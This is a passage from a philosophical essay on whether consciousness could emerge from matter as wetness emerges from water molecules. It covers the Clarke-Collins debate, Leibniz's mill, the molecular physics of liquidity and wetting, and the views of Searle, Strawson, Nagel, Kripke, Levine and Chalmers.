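He also offers a way to tell such powers from size and motion. However you cut up a piece of matter, the pieces still have size. But if you change one small part of an eye, its power to help us see may disappear. A power like that depends on how the parts fit together, so you wouldn't expect each part to have a small share of it. This answers Clarke's thought experiment. The parts of a clock won't tell the time if you spread them over three hundred miles or sweep them into a pile. They will if you put each one where it belongs, even though they are still as many distinct things as before.

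### Specific kinds and broad kinds

Another of Collins's examples is a round body, which need not have any round parts. Russell (1995), in *Hume's Treatise and the Clarke-Collins Controversy*, describes this example as a circle made of arcs, none of them circular. This led Collins to ask what "the same kind" means. He distinguished "numerical" powers from "generical" ones. A numerical power is specific, like being round or moving in a particular way, and a generical power is the broad family it belongs to, like shape or motion.

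Collins accepted the same-kind premise for broad kinds, since a body's shape comes from the shapes of its parts and its motion from their motions. But he rejected it for specific kinds, since a round body doesn't need round parts. He said that consciousness is a specific power, so a conscious brain doesn't need conscious parts either.

Clarke replied that the broad reading was all he needed. A circle and its arcs are all shapes, and one formula describes them. The harmony of a musical instrument, another of Collins's examples, is a motion in the strings and air, where it comes from other motions, and a sound in the listener's mind, where it comes from other sounds. But consciousness, he argued, is not a kind of shape or motion. If it came from the motions of particles, it would differ from them in its broad kind, not merely in its specific one. Clarke even quoted the materialist Hobbes, who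 had written that motion can produce only more motion.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rozemond (2009), in *Can Matter Think?*, thinks that Collins lost the argument by accepting the premise for broad kinds. In her view, he could then no longer say that consciousness was something new that emerged from matter, and had to say that it was itself a mode of motion. She considers this an unattractive early version of the theory that mental states are brain states.

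The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a different reading, on which Collins conceded nothing. He agreed with Locke that unthinking matter could not produce a mind by itself, but that God could give suitably organised matter the power to think. Locke thought God had already done something similar with colour and sound, since the motions that cause those sensations are nothing like them.

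Collins may well have believed this, but it doesn't support physicalism. If organised matter thinks only because God has added a power to it, then the matter and its organisation are not enough by themselves. They are at most lawfully sufficient, with God's decree in place of the dualist's basic law. A physicalist who accepts the premise for broad kinds has to say that consciousness belongs to the same broad kind as what neurons do, which is the option Rozemond finds unattractive.

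Later readers have disagreed about who won. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, whom Russell quotes, thought Collins had "by far the best of the argument". Attfield thinks Collins's case looks weak given what the two men agreed on, though he also thinks they agreed on too much.

### What follows from the parts

Attfield asks what Clarke meant by saying that the qualities of a whole "result" from those of its parts. He decides that Clarke meant the qualities of the whole can be logically deduced from those of the parts. But you can never deduce them from the qualities of the parts alone. Suppose you know that each of two curves keeps a constant distance from some point. You can't conclude that they form a circle until you know where each curve lies. Even the height of a wall depends on whether the bricks are stacked or side by side. So Clarke's premise must allow a statement of how the parts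 are related, which Attfield calls a "proposition of composition".

With that addition, the premise works for heights, weights and circles, but Attfield argues that it still fails for horses and clocks. A physiologist can't explain a horse's ability to run by finding an ability to run in its nerves and muscles. And he says we can suppose without contradiction that something has all the right parts for a clock, in the right arrangement, yet can't show the time.

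Collins's point about horses is convincing if running counts as its own kind of property. But Clarke could say that running is a motion of the whole horse that comes from the motions of its legs. The point about clocks depends on leaving out the laws of mechanics. With those laws, anyone who knows how the wheels mesh can work out that one hand goes round every hour and the other every twelve hours. They can't deduce that somebody designed the clock for that purpose. In the terms used earlier, the movement of the hands is weakly emergent, as are most of Collins's examples.

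Attfield concludes that consciousness is an irreducible quality of a whole animal or person. He thinks Collins was wrong to ascribe it to the brain, but he sees no need for a soul. If we can say that a horse lives and runs without supposing that an immaterial part does the living and running, we can also say that it is conscious without supposing such a part. This is a good reply to Clarke's last step, because something can be more than a heap of particles without being immaterial. But Attfield also says that a body could, without contradiction, have all the right human parts in the right order and be unable to think. If he is right, and if this remains true when we add the laws of physics, then the parts and their arrangement are not metaphysically sufficient for thought, and a physicalist can't use his answer.

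### The fallacy of composition

People often object that arguments like Clarke's commit the fallacy of composition, which is the mistake of assuming that what is true of every part must also be true of the whole. Every brick in a wall may weigh less than four kilograms, but the wall doesn't. Sometimes, though, the same reasoning reaches a true conclusion. If every brick is inside the garden, so is the wall. You can't tell which sort of case you have from the form of the argument alone, so you need to know something about the property.

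It is a fallacy of composition to conclude that no brain is conscious only because no neuron is. Clarke avoids this fallacy by stating a general premise about which properties carry over between parts and wholes, and his conclusion follows if that premise is true. He also accepts that a wall can be heavier than any of its bricks. Answering him requires showing that his premise is false or that he has misapplied it.

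Clarke supports his rule about wholes in two ways. First, he gives examples, such as sizes and motions. In all of these, physical qualities of the parts produce physical qualities of the whole, so they don't show whether physical qualities ever produce anything else. Second, he appeals to a principle about causes. In lectures in 1704, which Russell quotes, he said that nothing can give another thing a perfection it doesn't have "either actually in it self, or at least in higher degree". *Can Matter Think?* also traces his rejection of emergence to his views on causation. His rule therefore relies on the containment principle and has the same weaknesses.

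### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz made a similar argument in his *Monadology* (1714). He imagined a machine built so that it could think, feel and perceive, then enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

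A visitor inside an enormous clock would also see only wheels pushing wheels. She wouldn't find a part that tells the time, because only the whole clock does that. So it proves very little that she can't find perception by looking at the parts of Leibniz's mill one by one. Even if a certain pattern of movement in the mill were a feeling of warmth, she wouldn't notice the feeling, because the machine would have it and she would only be observing the parts.

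Leibniz has an answer to the first of these replies. The visitor to the clock could draw a plan of its wheels and work out how the hands must move. But it seems that she could not work out that the mill feels warmth, even with a complete plan of it and unlimited time. Leibniz, who designed a calculating machine, could say that such machines are like the clock. A plan of the wheels shows why the machine multiplies correctly, so multiplying, if it counts as thought, can be explained in a machine. The image of the mill is persuasive only for experience, because of the explanatory gap. The mill's having parts adds nothing, since nobody can explain how something without parts perceives either.

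### The unity of consciousness

Clarke's first argument, about the scattered particles, does not need the same-kind premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003), Kant named this sort of argument the "Achilles". It begins from the fact that, at any one time, you have a single experience of many things. When you hear a friend speak while you watch her face, one subject both hears and sees. In Kant's example, if you give each word of a verse to a different person, nobody thinks the whole verse.

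Now suppose that a brain has the thought. If each part of the brain has a piece of it, no part has the whole thought. If each part has all of it, there are many thinkers. If only one part has it, the others are unnecessary, and we can ask the same question about that part's own parts until we reach something indivisible.

But these three options leave out a fourth: the brain as a whole has the thought, and no part has any of it. Properties can belong to wholes in this way. A jury returns one verdict, and no juror holds a twelfth of it. Clarke would probably call a verdict an abstract name for what the jurors do, and say that consciousness is more real than that. Perhaps it is, but he would still need a reason to think that a real quality can't belong to a whole in the same way, and the only one he has is the same-kind premise or something close to it. Kant's example is also weaker than it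 looks, because his people don't communicate, whereas neurons do. Communication may not be enough, though. If the people told one another their words, each might come to think the whole verse, but there would still be no obvious reason to believe that the group did.

Clarke's view of the soul causes trouble for his argument. He would not rule out that souls take up space, because he thought a thing can act only where it is. Collins pointed out that a soul with a size would have a left side and a right side, and so parts. Clarke answered that the parts of space can't be separated, and perhaps the parts of a soul can't either. Attfield reports that Collins replied that if God can make a soul that takes up space and can't be divided, he could also make a piece of matter like that, and then it could think.

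Making the soul a point doesn't solve the problem. Hume, in the part of the *Treatise* that Russell discusses, says that what we see and touch has extension, and asks how a simple and indivisible soul could contain it. The experience of seeing a table includes its left and right ends. Someone who believes in a partless soul also has to explain how one thing can involve many, because the soul would have to have experiences with that much internal variety. Hume also says that when we look inwards we find no simple self, only a series of perceptions that memory ties together. Even if he is wrong about that, a unified experience need not have a partless owner.

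### Whether consciousness belongs to the same broad kind

Counterexamples to Clarke's premise are hard to find once it allows for the arrangement of the parts and covers only broad kinds of property. In his day, being alive might have seemed to be one. Uzgalis, who edited the correspondence, notes that later discoveries in chemistry and biology show how many properties depend on organisation. Biologists can now explain growth, healing and reproduction through the structure and movement of molecules, none of which is alive.

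Both sides can use this example. Collins was right that a quality can look unlike anything in matter and still come from the way matter is organised. But the explanation worked because growing and healing turned out to be things that molecules do together, so life is not an exception to Clarke's premise when the premise is read broadly. The biologists overturned an opinion about which broad kind of property life belongs to.

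A physicalist can therefore accept the premise and say that people have made the same mistake about consciousness, but she then has to explain why consciousness seems so different from anything neurons do. If it really is of a different broad kind, neurons can produce it only if the premise is false, and consciousness would be strongly emergent. Panpsychists avoid both options, but they must explain how the small experiences of a brain's parts could combine into one. The wetness of water helps us choose between these views only if there is some reason to think that consciousness, like wetness, consists in what the parts do together.

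## How wetness arises, and whether consciousness could arise the same way

People who compare the mind to the wetness of water seldom explain how that wetness arises. Water has to be liquid before it can wet anything, so the explanation has to cover both why water is liquid and how the liquid wets things.

### Why water is liquid

In a water molecule, one oxygen atom shares electrons with two hydrogen atoms. The oxygen pulls on those electrons more strongly, so it has a slight negative charge and the hydrogens have slight positive ones. Because opposite charges attract, a hydrogen in one molecule is drawn to the oxygen in another, forming a hydrogen bond.

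Molecules also jostle one another constantly, which tends to pull these bonds apart. The typical energy of this jostling is the temperature multiplied by the gas constant, which is 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin (a mole of water weighs 18 grams). At a room temperature of 298 kelvin, or 25°C, that is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 20 kilojoules per mole, eight times as much, while breaking one of the bonds inside a molecule takes about 460. The jostling therefore almost never breaks the molecules themselves. It does often break the bonds between them, because some collisions have much more energy than the average and because a molecule can swap one neighbour for another, which takes less energy than breaking free. A typical hydrogen bond in water lasts about a picosecond, or a millionth of a millionth of a second.

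At any moment, most molecules have bonds with three or four neighbours, so the water stays together instead of drifting off as a gas. But no molecule keeps the same neighbours for long, so the molecules slide past one another when you tip the glass, and the water pours. In ice, the same molecules stay in place in a lattice. A single molecule can't be liquid, because it has no other molecules to bond with or slide past.

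### Why water wets some surfaces

A liquid can wet some surfaces and not others. Mercury rolls off glass in beads. Water spreads over clean glass but forms beads on wax. Whether a liquid spreads or beads depends on how strongly its molecules attract one another compared with how strongly they attract the surface.

A molecule at the surface of a drop has fewer neighbours to bond with than one in the middle, so it takes energy to make more surface. The same is true of the surface of a solid, and of the boundary where a solid and a liquid meet. Physicists write the energy per unit of area as γ, the Greek letter gamma. When a drop sits still on a flat solid, Young's equation gives the angle at its edge:

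cos θ = (γSV − γSL) / γLV

- θ is the contact angle, which you measure through the liquid, between the solid and the surface of the drop.
- γSV is the energy per unit area of the boundary between the solid and the air (V stands for vapour).
- γSL is the energy per unit area of the boundary between the solid and the liquid.
- γLV is the energy per unit area of the boundary between the liquid and the air, also known as surface tension.

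When the drop spreads over one more unit of the solid's area, the bare solid surface shrinks by one unit, which lowers the surface energy by γSV. The covered solid surface grows by one unit, which raises the energy by γSL, and the drop's own surface grows by cos θ units, which raises it by γLV cos θ. The drop stops spreading when the decrease equals the sum of the two increases, and rearranging that balance gives Young's equation.

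For water in air, γLV is about 72 millijoules per square metre. On a plastic with a γSV of 44 and a γSL of 20, cos θ is 24 divided by 72, or about 0.33, so the contact angle is about 71 degrees and the drop forms a low dome. On a wax with values of 25 and 49, cos θ is about −0.33, so the angle is about 109 degrees and the drop forms a bead. By convention, a liquid wets a surface if the angle is below 90 degrees. On very clean glass, spreading lowers the energy so much that no angle can balance it, and the water flattens into a film.

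All three values of γ are averages over very many molecules. A single molecule has no edge at which you could measure an angle, so no water molecule is wet. The same water wets the plastic but not the wax, so wetness is a relation between a liquid and a surface. Both consist of molecules that attract one another.

### Being wet and feeling wet

"Wet" can also mean the way a wet thing feels. Human skin has no known receptors for moisture, and the feeling seems to come from coldness and touch together. This is why dry clothes from a cold washing line can feel damp, and why you may barely notice still water at skin temperature.

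The physics above explains why water spreads over your hand, but not why it feels wet. If "wetness" includes the feeling, the comparison with the mind fails because it assumes an experience from the start, as Clarke said about the scent of a rose. Suri and McClelland's example works only if they mean physical wetness, so the rest of this section uses the word in that sense.

### Explaining a property by what it does

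The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave a general account of explanations like this one, which philosophers call functional reduction. As the *Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind* (2013) describes it, the procedure comes down to three steps:

1. Define the property by what it does.
2. Find the physical thing that does it.
3. Use physical laws to show how that thing does it.

A mousetrap, for example, is anything that takes in a live mouse and leaves you with a dead or captive one. Traps can use springs, glue or cages. Once you know how a spring trap catches a mouse, you don't need a further explanation of why it is a mousetrap.

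The encyclopaedia applies the steps to cohesion in water. Something is cohesive if its parts attract one another. Water molecules do so because their charge is unevenly distributed, and the law of electrical attraction explains how. It also explains why water is so unlike hydrogen sulphide, which has sulphur in place of oxygen, doesn't form hydrogen bonds in the same way, and boils at about −60°C. The same method works for wetting. We define wetting by the way a liquid spreads, identify the attractions among the molecules of the liquid and the solid, and use Young's equation to work out their effect at the edge of a drop.

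Once you fix the molecules, their arrangement and the laws of physics, you don't have to add wetness. The physical facts are metaphysically sufficient for wetness, so wetness is weakly emergent.

Water's liquidity could have had no explanation in its molecules. The encyclopaedia describes imaginary water whose molecules have no uneven charges, and so no hydrogen bonds, but which is still liquid at room temperature. Physicists who knew everything about single atoms would wrongly predict a gas. They could still say what liquidity does, but they would find nothing in the molecules that produced it, so they would have to add a basic law that water holds together. In the 1920s, the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that some properties of chemical compounds really were like this. Within a few years, physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, and few people now take his view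 of chemistry seriously. His mistake is a reason not to be sure that a missing explanation can never be found.

With experience, the trouble starts at step 1. You could define pain as the state that tissue damage causes and that makes you cry out and pull your hand away. Neuroscientists have found many of the nerves and brain regions that play this role. But the definition seems to leave out that pain hurts. If so, a complete explanation of what pain does would not explain the hurting. A functionalist would answer that nothing is missing, because hurting is part of what the state does. The disagreement is about the definition, so more detail about the nerves won't settle it by itself.

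Step 1 is much easier for thought than for experience, because we can plausibly define adding numbers, recognising a face or remembering a name by what each does. Suri and McClelland use network models to attempt steps 2 and 3 for abilities like these. The wetness comparison therefore suits their proposal about thinking better than it suits experience.

### Searle's comparison

John Searle is the best-known defender of applying the comparison to consciousness itself. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he says that the mind–body problem has a fairly simple solution, at least in outline. In his view, neurons cause conscious states, and these states are higher-level features of the brain, like the liquidity of water, the transparency of glass or the solidity of a table. You can't point to one neuron that is thinking about your grandmother, just as you can't pick a wet molecule out of a glass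 of water.

Searle uses these examples only to show that it is logically consistent to say both that neurons cause consciousness and that consciousness is a feature of the brain they are part of. He grants that the analogies are imperfect, that nobody knows how neurons cause consciousness, and that finding out may take a revolution in neurobiology. But he says we already know that neurons do cause it.

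It isn't obvious what Searle means by "cause". He distinguishes two ways to explain why a pot of water is boiling, as the philosopher Dallas Willard recounts in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?* You can say that someone lit the stove, or that the molecules are moving fast enough for their pressure to match the pressure of the air. Lighting the stove causes the boiling in the sense used so far. But the boiling seems to be nothing more than the molecules moving in that way, so the moving molecules constitute it and cause it only in a looser sense.

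In a TEDxCERN talk, Searle said that liquidity is not "an extra juice squirted out by the H2O molecules" but a condition the system is in. That sounds like a claim about constitution rather than causation. Yet in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he says that only causal dependence matters for the mind–body problem. He contrasts this with goodness, which the features that make a thing good constitute rather than cause. He adds that two brains identical down to the last molecule would have the same mental states because the causes would be the same.

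The dualist with her basic law can accept that last claim too. If Searle means only that neurons reliably cause experience, his claim amounts to lawful sufficiency, and water is a poor comparison because its wetness needs no law of its own. If he means that experience is a condition of the neurons as liquidity is a condition of the molecules, the comparison fits, but he needs a reason for this claim beyond the fact that brains regularly produce experiences.

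### Why Searle thinks consciousness is irreducible

Searle also says that consciousness, unlike liquidity, can't be reduced to anything else. His explanation of the difference starts with the way physicists define heat and colour, which separates each from how it appears to us. We first learn about heat by feeling it, but physicists define it by the motion of molecules and treat the feeling of warmth as an effect that heat has on us. Similarly, they define red by the way a surface reflects light and set aside how red looks.

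You can't define consciousness in physical terms and set aside how it appears, because the appearance is what you wanted to explain. Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, gives the example of a pain in his lower back, which exists only because he feels it. A mountain or a hydrogen atom would still exist if nobody experienced it. If you defined pain as a certain pattern of neural firing and set aside how it feels, you would have set aside the pain. Searle concludes in his 1992 book that the irreducibility of consciousness is a trivial result of how we choose to define things and has no deep consequences for what the world is like.

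Searle is right about why the usual method fails, but his explanation weakens the comparison with water. Scientists could reduce heat, colour and wetness to the behaviour of molecules partly because they had set aside how hot, red and wet things feel. He admits that they didn't get rid of these feelings and only "stopped calling them by their old names". The feeling of wetness is therefore still among the experiences that nobody has explained. Since the method didn't have to explain that feeling to succeed with wetness, its success is no evidence that it will work on feelings.

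Several critics have therefore doubted that the result is trivial. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) argues that Searle's claim depends on an equivocation. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that Searle is in effect a property dualist and rejects only the name. That conclusion may be hasty, since Searle could be right that a feature of the brain can exist only for a subject and still be biological. But he can't use liquidity to support this, because liquidity can exist without a subject, as in a puddle on an uninhabited planet.

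### Strawson on families of concepts

Galen Strawson agrees with everything Searle says about water. You can get a liquid from molecules that aren't liquid, he writes, as easily as you can get a cricket team from eleven things that aren't cricket teams. But he denies that this helps explain experience. Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, points out that we explain liquidity using only a small family of physical notions, such as shape, size, mass, charge, number, position and motion. Liquidity is itself a matter of shape, position and motion, so we don't need any other kind of notion to explain it.

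The calculation behind Young's equation starts with the charges on molecules and the distances between them. These determine energies, the energies per unit of area give an angle, and the angle determines how far the water spreads. Each quantity is new, but someone who understands the earlier ones can see how it follows from them. To explain pain in the same way, you would start with charges, distances and the firing rates of neurons and end with something that hurts, but nobody knows what the step just before the pain would look like.

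This is Clarke's same-kind premise for broad kinds, with a clearer account of what a broad kind is. Clarke concluded from it that matter can't be conscious, while Strawson concludes that the basic constituents of matter must already involve experience.

Strawson considers the reply that water molecules are "proto-liquid", meaning that they aren't liquid but are suited to making up a liquid. Particles without experience might likewise be suited to making up experience. Strawson answers that if they are, something about them must make them suitable. Water molecules are suitable because their uneven charges and bent shape make them cling and slide. He thinks the appearance of experience would be magic if nothing made the particles suitable, and if something did, he can't see how they could be wholly without experience. Willard similarly objects to Searle that molecules are fit for their role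 in boiling or freezing, while nothing about brain cells seems to fit them for producing moods or sensations.

Strawson also doesn't think it helps to point out that life once seemed as mysterious as consciousness. He replies that science has explained only the parts of life that have nothing to do with experience. He asks us to imagine a machine that copies a child atom by atom. We could use physics, chemistry and biology to explain how the copy grows, digests and heals, but we couldn't explain its experience at all.

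Strawson has shown that liquidity isn't an example of getting from one family to another. He also wants to establish the stronger claim that experience couldn't arise from anything non-experiential. Suppose someone claimed that the basic constituents of the world are mathematical points with no size, and that enough of them in the right relations make up things that do have size. Strawson calls this absurd, and says that getting experience from what has none is equally absurd.

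The example is less convincing than Strawson thinks. Points a centimetre apart already stand in a spatial relation, so a thing could get its size from the distances between its parts even if each part had no size. The explanation would stay within the family of spatial notions, as with water. Physicists do treat electrons as points, although Strawson replies that anything with a field around it is already spread out. He then tries a more extreme case, in which things that aren't in space at all make up space. He admits that he knows almost nothing about whether this could happen and is relying on a gut feeling.

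He also says that if space turned out to come from something non-spatial, this would only show that he had picked a poor comparison for experience. Descartes protected his principle in a similar way when Mersenne brought up the flies. If every case of one kind of thing coming from another is taken to show that the two kinds weren't different enough, no example could count against either of them. One can reasonably accept his point about liquidity and still be unsure whether experience could come from things that have none.

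### Whether we have to see why it happens

Nagel (1979) uses water in much the same way as Strawson, though his example is boiling. In *Panpsychism*, he says that true causes make their effects happen, and don't merely come before them regularly. Given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure has to boil if you heat it beyond a certain point. He also says that a diamond's weight and crystal structure follow from its atoms and the way they fit together. Its hardness and glitter follow too, once you include other things involved, such as whatever scratches it or shines on it. Wetness is like the diamond's hardness, because it depends on the surface as well as the water.

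Nagel thinks an explanation of experience would have to meet the same standard. If scientists found that people whose bodies are in a certain physical state always feel a certain way, that would be a correlation, and Nagel wants to know what about the state makes the feeling occur. He thinks there must be something, because touching a hot pan obviously causes pain. But he doesn't believe a purely physical description could ever explain why the feeling occurs. He argues that any creature clever enough could understand the physical facts about your brain, whatever its own senses were like, but would need a point of view like yours to understand fully what your experiences are like. So he infers that the constituents of the brain also have nonphysical properties that we haven't discovered.

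Nagel agrees with people who compare the mind to water that the properties of a whole must follow from its parts and their relations, and he uses water to show what this means. He differs because he thinks the known physical properties of the parts aren't enough to account for consciousness. The comparison can make consciousness seem less mysterious, but it also sets a demanding standard that no theory of consciousness has met.

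In his 1998 paper, Searle calls this the most challenging of the objections he discusses. His main reply is that we know brains cause consciousness, so not knowing how is no reason to doubt it. Once we understand the heart, we can see that blood has to flow through the arteries when the muscle contracts, and he guesses that a full theory of the brain would give us the same sense of necessity. He points out that people in the seventeenth century found it mysterious that a blow to the body should cause a sensation, while we find it natural that a man whose foot is caught in a press is in terrible pain.

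Searle is right that we can know that something happens without knowing how, as people once knew that willow bark relieves pain. But our confidence that the man is in pain comes from long experience of injuries, and it doesn't help us see why the firing of certain neurons should hurt. Searle also mentions electromagnetism, which seemed to have no place in Newton's physics, but it is a poor precedent for the wetness model. Physicists tried for decades to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, and in the end they accepted electric charge and electromagnetic fields as basic, with laws of their own. Searle uses both electromagnetism and the pumping of the heart as encouragement, but they support opposite views of what a solution would be. If consciousness is like electromagnetism, we will have to add something to our list of basic things, which we won't have to do if it is like the pumping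 of the heart.

In his 1992 book, Searle tries another reply, which Robinson (2004) examines in *Searle and Subjectivity*. Robinson observes that we can understand why a collection of water molecules has to be liquid at certain temperatures, but not why any collection of neurons has to be in pain. He concludes that we have no reason to believe that pain is related to neurons as liquidity is to molecules. He argues only that Searle has given us no grounds for saying the relation is the same, not that it is different.

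Searle replies that we should expect the necessity to be hard to see, even if it is there. When we understand liquidity, we picture both the molecules and the flowing water. But we can't picture our own experience from the outside, alongside the neurons, because all our picturing takes place within experience. So the comparison between consciousness and liquidity could be correct even though it will never feel as satisfying as the explanation of water.

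Robinson answers that we can understand a process without picturing it. Nobody can see a water molecule, but we understand why water flows because we know, for example, that parts which offer one another little resistance tend to move when nothing holds them back. In the same sense, we know what pain is, and we know a good deal about neurons. Searle might say that we know pain directly and neurons only indirectly, but he would then have to explain why this difference should prevent us from understanding how neurons produce pain.

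Robinson is right that Searle hasn't explained it, but the idea behind the reply is better than Searle's version of it. If we had a good explanation of why brains like ours would find the link between neurons and pain puzzling even when nothing was missing, our puzzlement would be weaker evidence that something is missing. That explanation would need much more than the point that we can't step outside our own experience.

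### Collections, structures and inner states

In *Searle on Mind and Brain*, Colin McGinn argues more bluntly that liquidity is a property of collections, which you get when you put enough molecules together, and that consciousness isn't. He says that when you put neurons together, you get a brain region, which is a larger and more complicated piece of tissue. He compares neurons to molecules that won't slide over each other, and concludes that Searle's favourite comparison, with liquidity, disproves Searle's theory.

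The joke about liquefying the brain doesn't work against Searle, because he doesn't think that any heap of neurons is conscious. Even the liquidity of water depends on how the molecules interact, since the same molecules can form ice, and a liquefied brain has lost the connections that matter. McGinn also asks whether some other relation between neurons could add up to a mind, and says that we can't discern one. That is true at present, but it only shows that the theory is unfinished. His stronger objection is that Searle has at best a placeholder for a theory. If we call consciousness a higher-level feature of the brain, we know where to look for an explanation but don't yet have one. The same would have been true of calling liquidity a higher-level feature of water before anybody knew about hydrogen bonds.

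Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) give a version of the objection in *Position: Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They argue that every emergent property scientists understand is a matter of structure, function or behaviour. Wetness is a way that large numbers of molecules behave together, and life is a process that sustains itself. An observer could in principle describe either completely from the outside. They say that consciousness is none of these, because it is a private state that exists from the inside. They conclude that it could arise only through strong emergence, which they think would amount to a miracle.

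Bekkers and Ciaunica describe wetness accurately, and their description helps explain the difference they see between it and consciousness. But they need to establish that consciousness isn't a matter of structure, function or behaviour, which functionalists deny. They recognise this, and accept that the view that a feeling simply is a brain process is coherent. They say they start from a different axiom, that experience is real and irreducible. Readers who share this axiom will think the wetness comparison fails, but the argument gives other readers little reason to accept the axiom. Bekkers and Ciaunica are also idealists, who hold that experience is more basic than matter, so they don't need experience to emerge from anything.

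They support their view with a perfect computer simulation of a rainstorm, which would predict the whole storm without making anything inside the computer wet. They compare this with a physical theory of the brain, which could describe everything the brain does without explaining why there is a feeling. But the simulation's dryness doesn't show that physics leaves anything about rain unexplained, and by their own account physics explains the wetness of rain completely. A description needn't have the properties of what it describes, so a description of pain wouldn't hurt even if it explained pain perfectly. Near the end of the example they move from being wet to the *feeling* of being wet, and only the feeling is hard to explain.

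### How much the comparison proves

One version of the objector's argument relied on the claim that a whole can't have a property its parts lack. Water refutes this, because it is wet and none of its molecules are. Roundness and sweetness had already cast doubt on the claim, but wetness is a particularly clear case, since we can follow the explanation from the charges on a molecule to the shape of a drop without adding a soul or any other extra ingredient.

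The objector can give up the general claim and still have an argument:

1. Physical facts about parts and their arrangement guarantee only further facts about structure and behaviour.
2. The fact that there is something it is like to be in pain is not a fact about structure or behaviour.
3. So physical facts about neurons and their arrangement don't guarantee it.

Water is not a counterexample to this argument. Wetness fits step 1 because it is a fact about structure and behaviour, but it doesn't show whether step 2 is true, since that step is about pain. A physicalist who wants to use the comparison has to argue separately that step 2 is false because pain is more like wetness than it seems. Without that argument, "consciousness emerges as wetness does" is a hypothesis about what consciousness is, and the example of water shows only that a hypothesis of this form can be true of something.

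The objector also needs to support step 2. Many people find it obvious, but it once seemed just as obvious that growth and healing could not be molecular processes. It isn't enough to point out that neurons don't look like feelings, because hydrogen bonds don't look like puddles either. Even if both steps are true, it follows only that neurons are not metaphysically sufficient for pain. They could still be lawfully sufficient for it, and a better comparison would then be the imaginary water that holds together without hydrogen bonds.

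## Physicalist answers to the missing explanation

Chemists can explain why water is liquid by describing its molecules, but nobody can explain in that way why a brain in a certain state is in pain. The objector thinks the explanation is missing because something besides the brain is needed. Physicalists deny this, so they need another account of why the explanation is missing, or of why it only seems to be missing.

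### Heat and pain

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argues against identity theorists, who say that pain is identical to a brain process. Philosophers usually call that process "the firing of C-fibres", although real C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry signals from the body towards the spinal cord. Kripke admits that he knows virtually nothing about C-fibres, but his argument does not depend on which physical process is chosen.

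The statement "the first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals" is true, because Benjamin Franklin was both, but it could have been false, because he might never have invented bifocals. Kripke thinks that "heat is the motion of molecules" is different, because "heat" and "the motion of molecules" each pick out the same thing in every possible world. If they pick out one thing, there is no possible world with heat and no moving molecules, because a thing can't exist without itself. In the same way, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could occur without the other.

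Yet in both cases it seems that one could occur without the other. Kripke explains that it seems so with heat because we confuse heat with the way it feels. We imagine a world in which something else causes the sensation of heat in people, or one in which moving molecules don't cause that sensation. These worlds are possible, but in both of them heat is still the motion of molecules.

This explanation doesn't work for pain. If you imagine C-fibres firing in someone who feels no pain, you have imagined C-fibres firing without pain, since being in pain is just feeling it. In Kripke's picture of God creating the world, God only had to set molecules moving to create heat, and making creatures feel it was a separate task. To create pain, it seems that God had to make C-fibres fire and also make creatures feel this as pain, rather than as a tickle or as nothing. If that was further work, then pain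 and the firing of C-fibres are two different things. Kripke concludes that identity theorists can't defend themselves by comparing pain with heat, though he doesn't claim to have ruled out every other defence.

### The explanatory gap

The term "explanatory gap" comes from Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). Levine shares Kripke's intuition about pain but doubts that it proves the identity theory false, because something can seem possible without being possible. He thinks the intuition shows that something is unexplained.

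Before physicists discovered what heat was, people knew it as whatever makes mercury expand in a thermometer, makes some gases rise, and so on. The motion of molecules explains how all of this happens, so nothing about heat is left to explain. The firing of C-fibres explains how a pin in your finger makes you pull your hand away. But it doesn't explain why the firing feels the way it does, and as far as anyone can tell from studying the fibres, it might have felt different. Levine gives the example of looking at a ripe apple and a cucumber. A full account of the processes in your eyes and brain would explain how you tell red from green, but not why the process that goes with the apple comes with the experience of red, when you can just as easily imagine it coming with the experience of green.

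Explanations have to stop somewhere. Levine notes that physicists don't derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, and he is happy to leave it unexplained. But he expects such unexplained facts to concern the basic features of the universe. As far as we know, only highly organised things like brains have experiences, so it would be odd if a new basic fact appeared at that level.

The gap also makes it hard to know which physical process pain is. Suppose we met aliens who behave as we do when injured, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic, with "D-valves" opening in them where C-fibres fire in us. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens don't feel it, or it might be either that or the opening of D-valves. Levine can't see what evidence could decide between these. If we understood why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could check whether the valves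 have the same feature.

In 1983 Levine stressed that physicalism could be true despite the gap. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has moved towards strong emergence in his later work.

### The zombie argument

Chalmers concludes that physicalism is false. In philosophy, a zombie is a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person. It says "ouch" when it stubs its toe and may even write books about the mystery of consciousness, but it has no experiences.

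In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) sets out the argument in steps. Here P is the complete physical truth about the universe, and E is some truth about experience, such as that somebody is in pain.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and E is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

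Something is conceivable in this sense only if careful reasoning would reveal no contradiction in it, so being able to picture it isn't enough. For example, a largest prime number isn't conceivable in this sense, even if it seems to be, because Euclid proved that there can't be one. Step 3 holds because physicalism requires P to be metaphysically sufficient for E, and a single possible world with P but without E would show that it isn't.

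The argument doesn't challenge the claim that physical processes are sufficient for consciousness under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers says zombies probably can't exist under those laws and that a brain with the right physical properties inevitably has experiences, so he would expect a perfect copy of you to be conscious.

The argument also gives little support to belief in souls. A commenter on the blog post *Conceivably possible zombies* points out that adding a nonphysical ingredient doesn't make zombies harder to conceive. We can still imagine a creature that has a brain and the extra ingredient but no experience, unless we define the ingredient as something that makes its owner conscious.

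### Whether the zombie argument begs the question

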